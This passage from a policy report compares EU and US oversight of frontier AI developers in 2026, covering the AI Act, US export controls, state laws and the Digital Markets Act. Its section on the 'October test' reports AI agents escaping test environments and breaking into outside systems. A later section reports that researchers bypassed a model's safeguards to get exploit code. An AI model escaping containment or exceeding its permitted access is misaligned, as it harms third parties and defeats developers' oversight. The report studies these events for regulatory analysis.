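The main change was a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or border control. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, will now apply from 2 August 2028. Under the Omnibus, the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission is left to write safety requirements for it under the machinery rules. The Omnibus also extends the relief for small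 companies to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million, but the leading American developers are far too large to qualify.

The Omnibus did not delay the duties on the most capable models. Reed Smith's summary lists no change to them, and the amended Article 51 keeps both ways of classifying a model as posing systemic risk. The AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August as planned, six days after the Omnibus took effect. The delay to the high-risk rules mainly helps the employers, hospitals and manufacturers that build products on American models. A US developer benefits directly only if it sells a high-risk system itself.

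Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It gave providers of systems already on the market until the same date to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. It also clarified which products the AI Office supervises when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

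### The Commission's powers since August 2026

When informal dialogue with a provider is not enough, the AI Office can send a formal request for information. A company that does not answer may get a second request, and after that the Commission can fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that companies can also be fined for giving misleading answers or blocking evaluations, even if the model complies.

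If documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can ask for the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, and for the ability to change the system's internal state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, since the company could otherwise adjust the model to pass their tests.

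The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. To judge their independence, it considers any contract they have had with the developer, or with a competing developer, during at least the previous twelve months. This guards against bias, but it may also exclude some of the best candidates, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

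After an evaluation, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the rules for medicines, the Act does not require developers to get approval before a launch. But in urgent cases the Commission can use a preliminary finding to stop a developer from offering a model, even before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

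Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and gives the provider at least 21 days to reply. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct took place, or after the conduct ended if it was continuous. The fine is capped at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The higher cap of €35 million or 7 percent, which CADE mentions, applies to the Act's prohibited practices.

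Before August, the Commission relied more on cooperation. Anthropic agreed only in June, after months of European requests, to let the Commission examine Mythos, according to The Next Web. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that from August, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

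### The first requests

The AI Office made its first formal requests in late August 2026. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, and more than 30 AI companies about copyright.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

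The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions. The larger number is therefore weak evidence of how many companies worried the AI Office on safety grounds. It shows that many providers had neglected one of the simplest duties in the Act a year after it began to apply.

### The October test

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 posed a harder problem for the AI Office. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

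Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

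Virkkunen confirmed the wider round of requests in two speeches but named no companies. She gave the first on 9 October to the Scientific Panel, which had met specifically to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. She said the questions covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. In Dublin five days later, she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. In December, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests.

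Lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened. The Act excludes unreleased research models from its definition of a general-purpose model and exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both breaches happened during tests. On this view, the Commission could regulate the models once the companies sold them in the EU, but not a laboratory accident before then.

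The Act's text also offers some support for the Commission's side. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from the development of a model, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to development at all. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company says it intended its model to attack outsiders.

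Much may depend on which models were involved. The exemption is a strong defence if the model never reached the market, but a company can hardly call a model an unreleased prototype if it was already selling it in the EU. The case is less clear for a model that was unreleased at the time but went on sale later, and this is probably where Article 55's wording on development helps the Commission most. If the companies win on this point, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months with little supervision under the Act, even if the model was able to reach computers in Europe.

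By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. Even then, the Commission would have to issue preliminary findings and hear the companies before it could fine them.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

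*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Ursula von der Leyen, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He thinks the Commission works too slowly for AI. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, had complained that Europe responded to the Hugging Face breach with silence. That criticism was a little early, because the AI Office did not yet have its powers.

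Staffing is a more lasting problem. The AI Office has 145 people, but only 38 work in its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. That seems sensible, because a single evaluation with access to a model's weights could occupy several specialists for weeks, and these developers release new models every few months.

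### Does the Act change what companies do outside Europe?

Some of the Act's duties are hard to confine to the EU. Securing a model's weights against theft also protects the developer's American customers, since a stolen copy is equally dangerous wherever it was stolen. So does testing that uncovers a dangerous ability before release. A company can more easily limit labels and user notices to the EU.

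Companies outside the EU pay attention to the Act. Nearly half of those that cite it in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to research reported in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). But a company can mention a law without changing much, and some of these companies may expect to enter the European market later. The finding covers companies in general, most of which do not build frontier models.

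The Act's effect on frontier developers is hard to separate from what they were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, and the Code of Practice borrowed from that approach. The Code may have made such frameworks harder to abandon, because a signatory now has to explain changes to a regulator. The Act's duties did not ensure adequate containment, since the two companies' agents broke into outside systems almost a year after the duties began to apply.

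There is better evidence that the Act has changed what developers tell the authorities. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the breach at Hugging Face, although Hugging Face is an American platform and the breach happened during a test. Both companies then handed over documents before the AI Office formally demanded them.

European rules can also lead a company to keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU some of its Llama models that process images, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over data protection, so the AI Act was at most part of the reason. When a developer keeps a model out of Europe, customers elsewhere get it without any changes the AI Office might have required.

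## What oversight does the United States itself exercise over its AI developers?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Congress has not required frontier developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or to report incidents. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to force two of the most capable models off the market, and it delayed the release of another by request. California and New York have passed their own safety laws, which the administration wants to override.

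### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

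Under the order, those 30 days run before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, although they are often described as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the framework. The EU's rules would require its developer to assess that danger.

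Under Section 3(c) of the order, the section cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, has sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

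### Export controls as a way to stop a release

The controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

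Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the Commerce Department had the legal power to do this. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

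The government's best reply is probably that a competitor can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, giving access to the model starts to look like transferring the technology. The essay rejects this argument because the same rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question may stay open until the department tries to impose such controls again.

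Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting US restrictions on Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

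Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it refuses harmless programming requests more often. It is uncertain how much this improved safety, because every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Export controls are also poorly suited to making a model safer. The letter did not restrict Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A developer that could check would have had to cut off a hospital in Lyon but could have kept serving a criminal in Ohio. The controls also depend on the developer's ability to withdraw access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

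### Is this licensing in practice?

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked for the limit, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had been showing the government its plans for a month and had not expected such severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote publicly that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

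Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. He makes the fuller case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government sets the standard for a model, helps choose who gets it first, and decides when the public can have it. Conner thinks these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner's later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), concentrates on what remains unknown about the framework, such as which models it covers and who has been allowed to see it.

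The text of the June order does not support Conner's further claim that the administration's conduct is a "stark contradiction" of it. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises. Section 5(a) leaves every agency's other legal powers intact, and Commerce relied on one of those powers when it wrote to Anthropic. The administration can accurately say that the order created no licensing requirement, even though Commerce imposed an export licence requirement ten days later.

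His claim about practice is better supported, and Anthropic's settlement is stronger evidence for it than the GPT-5.6 launch. The order makes early testing voluntary, but Anthropic now takes part knowing that Commerce can bring the controls back if the company fails to cooperate on future models. OpenAI could in principle have refused, since nobody has reported a legal order against it.

An ordinary licensing system would include published standards and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American arrangement the worst version of licensing because the government acted arbitrarily and after the model's release. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any permit system without a basis in statute. That may be right, but someone would have to sue first, and a frontier developer has strong reasons not to. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s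 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made open hostility with the administration risky.

The secrecy matters more because the government and Anthropic were already in dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce would have treated another company the same way. Conner warns that a president could hold back one developer's model while clearing a competitor's.

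### The September pact

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists their companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta signed despite having refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the Code, are not among the six.

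Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board will review the auditor's reports. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the commitments also include protections against models gaining unintended access to other systems, the kind of failure that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer.

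Most checking of AI developers happens inside the company or under a contract with it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the pact after consulting the industry. He called the pact "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes that it is not legally enforceable. The signatories did accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later, a real concession from an administration that campaigns against AI rules.

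### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The model in the earlier calculation, which used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

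The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

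SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. But they must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not be reportable on that ground.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes duties similar to California's, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These sums are small for a frontier developer and far below the AI Act's maximum fines.

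The administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to remove state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected California and Colorado to be the most likely targets. On 20 March the White House issued four pages of recommendations for legislation, according to treeofwoe's *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026). The administration needs legislation or a court ruling to override state laws because a president cannot cancel them by executive order.

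### How the American and European systems compare

| | EU AI Act | US federal government | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Framework and pact voluntary; export controls binding | Binding; New York from January 2027 |
| Publicity | Rules public; most documents from developers confidential | Pact public; framework unpublished; benchmark classified | Developers publish safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports confidential |
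| Independence of testing | AI Office can test a model or appoint experts | Agencies test by agreement; companies engage auditors | No testing by the state |
| Sanctions | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal | None for breaking the pact; export controls can stop access at once | Fines up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
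| Are foreigners protected? | Yes, people in the EU whatever their nationality | Not directly; export controls restrict foreigners' access | Indirectly, through published information and safer models |

US oversight is harsher than much commentary suggests, because that commentary compares the EU only with the September pact. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), for example, contrasts European fines with a pledge that has no legal force. Its description of the pact is accurate. However, when the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon, the company announced the shutdown the same day. The European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any frontier developer by early December. American companies may therefore have more to fear from their own government, although European law gives them far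 better means of predicting and contesting decisions.

The two systems also differ in how they choose outside testers. The Commission checks whether outside experts have had recent contracts with the developer, whereas under the pact the auditor works for the developer. Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, and their reports are still useful, but they have detailed legal standards to follow and a regulator to answer to, which AI auditors do not yet have.

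The treatment of foreigners is probably the hardest difference for European negotiators to resolve. American testing can make a model safer for everyone who uses it, but its purpose is American security. Commerce first restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners. Conner also asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office could demand access to a model that Washington has told its developer not to share.

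### Are American safeguards coming anyway?

Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission thinks the gap between European and American AI oversight is smaller than it looks. At a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, she said that Europe regulates in advance while American protections often come through court cases. She also pointed to hundreds of state-level rules (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

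Her hosts argued the opposite. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched the Carolina Principles, a call for G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers should not regard each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

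Stan tests Virkkunen's claim against a settlement that Meta reached with 51 attorneys general in August, in which it agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement shows that American litigation can change a product as much as regulation can, but it concerned social media and came after years of alleged harm. Courts are poorly placed to deal with a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because someone must act before there is a loss to sue over. The laws in California and New York are better evidence for Virkkunen's claim, and they apply before harm occurs, much as Europe's do. But they give no state agency the AI Office's power to examine a model or order its withdrawal.

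Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings and subpoena the unpublished framework, which could answer some of Conner's questions without any new law. They can also refuse to override the states. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Members have already introduced two bills in this area, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Any such law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

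## How do European competition rules apply to AI developers?

So far the European Commission has mostly used competition rules to help AI developers reach users through platforms that Google, Meta and other large companies own. OpenAI stands to gain from several of these cases. The same rules could also restrict OpenAI if ChatGPT becomes a gateway that other businesses depend on. The Commission has not designated any standalone AI product under the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

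### Two ways the DMA reaches AI

A 2024 Commission policy brief, quoted in Kirkwood's *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (2025), describes two ways the DMA can apply to generative AI. The more common way is through AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, such as AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results.

Several of a gatekeeper's duties matter for AI. It must not favour its own products, must let users change default settings easily, and must give outside developers access to the operating-system features that its own products use. It also needs a user's consent before combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, which limits the data it can use to train or run an AI model. Some of these duties have already changed products. Microsoft has let users reassign the Copilot key, a keyboard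 button that opens its assistant, to other AI services, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026).

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has gaps in its coverage of generative AI. Kirkwood reports an argument by Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her co-authors that the DMA's ban on making people sign up for one service in order to use another applies only between core platform services, which do not include generative AI. On their reading, Google has more freedom to tie its Gemini assistant to its other products than it would if Gemini were a core platform service.

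The other route is for an AI product to qualify as a core platform service itself. The DMA lists ten kinds, and two of them, search engines and virtual assistants, could fit a chatbot. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls a device. An AI agent that books flights fits this definition more easily than a chatbot that only drafts text. No company has notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that meets the thresholds for designation.

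### Thresholds, duties and fines

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

- **Size:** EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the service in at least three member states.
- **Users:** at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
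- **Duration:** user numbers above both levels in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. It can then argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. By April 2026 the Commission had received 15 such arguments and accepted seven outright. In February 2026 it decided not to designate Apple Maps or Apple's advertising service, although both had met the thresholds.

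The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the quantitative thresholds if a market investigation finds that it is still an important gateway. It did this with the iPad's operating system in 2024.

A new gatekeeper has six months to comply. The Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent if it repeats a similar infringement for the same service within eight years. After three infringement decisions in eight years, the Commission can investigate whether the company breaks the rules systematically, and may order it to sell part of its business. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, a first DMA fine could reach €2 billion, compared with €600 million under the AI Act's rules for models. Actual fines have been much lower. The Commission fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or let Meta combine their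 data for advertising, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

### Would ChatGPT qualify?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on illegal content and other risks from online services, requires OpenAI to publish EU user numbers for ChatGPT's search function. The latest figure below comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. The earlier ones appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, Euronews (2025) and Search Engine Journal.

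| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As reported for 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT search now has more than four times the number of end users required under the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI's valuation, about $500 billion in October 2025, also passes the size test. The business-user test is probably easy to meet too, because for search engines the Act counts businesses whose websites are in the index.

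The duration test is the obstacle for ChatGPT search, which was well below 45 million users in 2024 and appears to have passed that level for 2025 as a whole. If it stays above that level, 2025, 2026 and 2027 would be its first three qualifying years, and the presumption could apply from early 2028. This estimate assumes that OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year and that a count under the DMA would be close to these figures, which OpenAI says it calculated solely for the DSA.

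One report in July 2026 suggested that the Commission might act sooner, but it appears to have confused the DMA with the DSA. Bonini (2026), in *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights*, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed that ChatGPT's user numbers exceeded the thresholds and that a DMA "gatekeeper" designation was possible. Stan (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules*, reported that the plan concerned the DSA, and later events support this. Both laws use a threshold of 45 million users, which may explain the confusion.

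That assessment ended on 31 August, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security. These duties do not require OpenAI to open ChatGPT to competitors.

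The decision may still matter for the DMA, since the Commission has formally treated ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", although the test would be harder to meet. They also note that people often use ChatGPT without searching the web. If the Commission designated only the search function under the DMA, OpenAI could argue that the rules did not cover the rest of the product. Treating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant might bring more of it under the rules.

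### The April 2026 review

The DMA requires the Commission to review it every three years. The first report, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), came out on 28 April 2026 and concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose" and did not need to be amended. At that point, the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services.

AI and cloud computing were the most prominent issues in the public consultation, and the staff document sorts the views on AI into three groups. Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly, especially on access to operating systems and search data. A large number wanted to extend the law, some by adding generative AI to the list of services. A few wanted to require gatekeepers to hand over model parameters or users' chat histories. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers, said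 AI was already very competitive and it was too early to intervene.

The Commission's position was closest to the first group's. It promised to assess whether some generative AI services should count as virtual assistants, and left open the possibility of a market investigation into whether AI needs its own category. On cloud computing, it pointed to the investigations already under way.

Two days later, the European Parliament adopted its own resolution, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), asking the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers use AI search and assistants to weaken competition, for instance through default settings or by favouring certain results. The resolution names Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri, Meta's WhatsApp AI, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot. The request covers only tools that are designated services or part of one, which leaves out ChatGPT.

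Parliament also asked the Commission to assess closely whether cloud providers should be designated as gatekeepers, to coordinate guidance on the DMA and the AI Act, and to hire more enforcement staff. It called the fines so far "relatively modest" and objected to foreign pressure to weaken the DMA. That pressure comes mainly from Washington. Parliament did not ask for a new AI category, and it warned against reopening the DMA's scope unless enforcement gaps or major market changes clearly justified it. The resolution is not binding, but it gave the Commission little reason to propose a new law.

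### Access to Android and to Google's search data

The most important DMA decisions on AI so far concern Google. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two "specification proceedings", in which it sets out how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty it already has. In such proceedings the Commission does not accuse the company of breaking the law and cannot fine it, but it can open a separate non-compliance case if the company ignores the decision.

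One proceeding dealt with Android, Google's operating system for phones. An AI assistant is much more useful if it can act inside other apps or respond to a spoken command, and Google controls the features that allow this. If only Google's Gemini can use them, a rival may lose users even if its model is better. The other proceeding dealt with search data. Google has years of data on what people search for and click on, which a new search service needs to improve its results.

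In July 2026, the Commission issued binding decisions on Google's Android and search data (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). The Android decision covers 11 features (Sweezy, 2026, *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*). By July 2027, Google must give other assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has, and it must start sharing search data by January 2027 (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*). The Commission's reason was that rivals "do not compete on equal terms" (Público, 2026, *La Comisión Europea exige a Google que abra Android a IA desarrollada*, in Spanish). Google had warned in January that further rules could compromise privacy and security.

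Gemini will keep much of its advantage on Android for the year until the deadline, which is a long time in this market. The search decision could matter more to OpenAI. When the Commission opened the case, it said chatbots with search functions might be able to claim Google's search data, which Google must anonymise and offer on fair terms. ChatGPT's classification as a search engine under the DSA should make that claim easier. But if the Commission later designates ChatGPT as a search engine under the DMA, OpenAI will also have to share its own search data with competitors.

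### The cloud investigations

Most independent developers rent their computing power, often from companies that sell competing AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could use that position to favour their own models or make it expensive to leave. Cloud computing has been on the DMA's list of core platform services from the start, but by the time of the review the Commission had not designated any cloud service. In 2023 the large providers told the Commission that they did not meet the thresholds. Respondents to the consultation blamed the definitions of business users and end users, which suit an app store better than rented computing power.

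On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are important gateways even though they fall short of the DMA's thresholds. It aimed to finish within 12 months, and its annual report described both as ongoing in May 2026. If the Commission designates either service, the DMA's duties will apply to that service six months later.

In a third investigation, the Commission is examining whether those duties suit cloud computing. The investigation covers obstacles to switching providers, limits on access to data, bundled products and one-sided contracts. The Commission planned to report within 18 months, by May 2027, and may propose changes to the duties. This inquiry could be more important than the other two, because legislators wrote many of the DMA's duties with consumer platforms in mind. For example, a rule about default browsers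 doesn't help a developer who can't move its training data and software to another cloud provider.

### Meta, WhatsApp and the Italian case

The Commission uses ordinary competition law for conduct the DMA does not clearly cover. In the WhatsApp case, the theory of harm is that Meta used its strength in messaging to gain an advantage in the newer market for AI assistants. A new assistant that loses access to WhatsApp while people are still forming habits may never recover.

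This is why the Commission moved to interim measures. It notified Meta of possible measures in February 2026 and sent new charges on 15 April, after Meta replaced its ban with a fee. The June order is temporary, and the Commission still has to decide whether Meta broke the law before it can impose a fine or a permanent remedy.

Italy's competition authority acted first, opening a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to place Meta AI inside WhatsApp without users asking for it. The authority suspected Meta of tying, in which a dominant company uses one product to push another on its customers. In November it added Meta's new terms for rival assistants to the case, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms while it investigated. Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from its ban on rival assistants. When the Commission opened its own case in December, it left Italy out to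 avoid duplicating the work.

The Italian order came almost six months before the Commission's. A national authority can evidently act faster on AI, but its order applies only in its own country, and a start-up needs access to more than Italian phone numbers to build a European business.

### Google and publishers' content

On 9 December 2025, the Commission opened another Article 102 case, over the material Google uses for its AI. News sites and other publishers depend on Google Search for visitors. The Commission suspects that Google uses their articles in AI Overviews and its chat-style AI Mode without fair payment, and that publishers cannot refuse without losing their place in search results. The case also covers YouTube, where Google requires people who upload videos to let it use them, including for AI training, but bars rival developers from training on them.

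Google may be exploiting publishers and video makers by imposing unfair terms on them. It may also be shutting out rival AI developers, who have to do without the material or pay for it. These two theories of harm could lead to different remedies. Letting publishers opt out of AI uses while staying in search would protect them, but it would not help an AI start-up obtain videos.

In its April 2026 review, the Commission still described the investigation as recently opened, and it had not proposed a remedy. It was separately monitoring whether AI Overviews comply with Google's gatekeeper duties under the DMA.

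### Partnerships with AI developers

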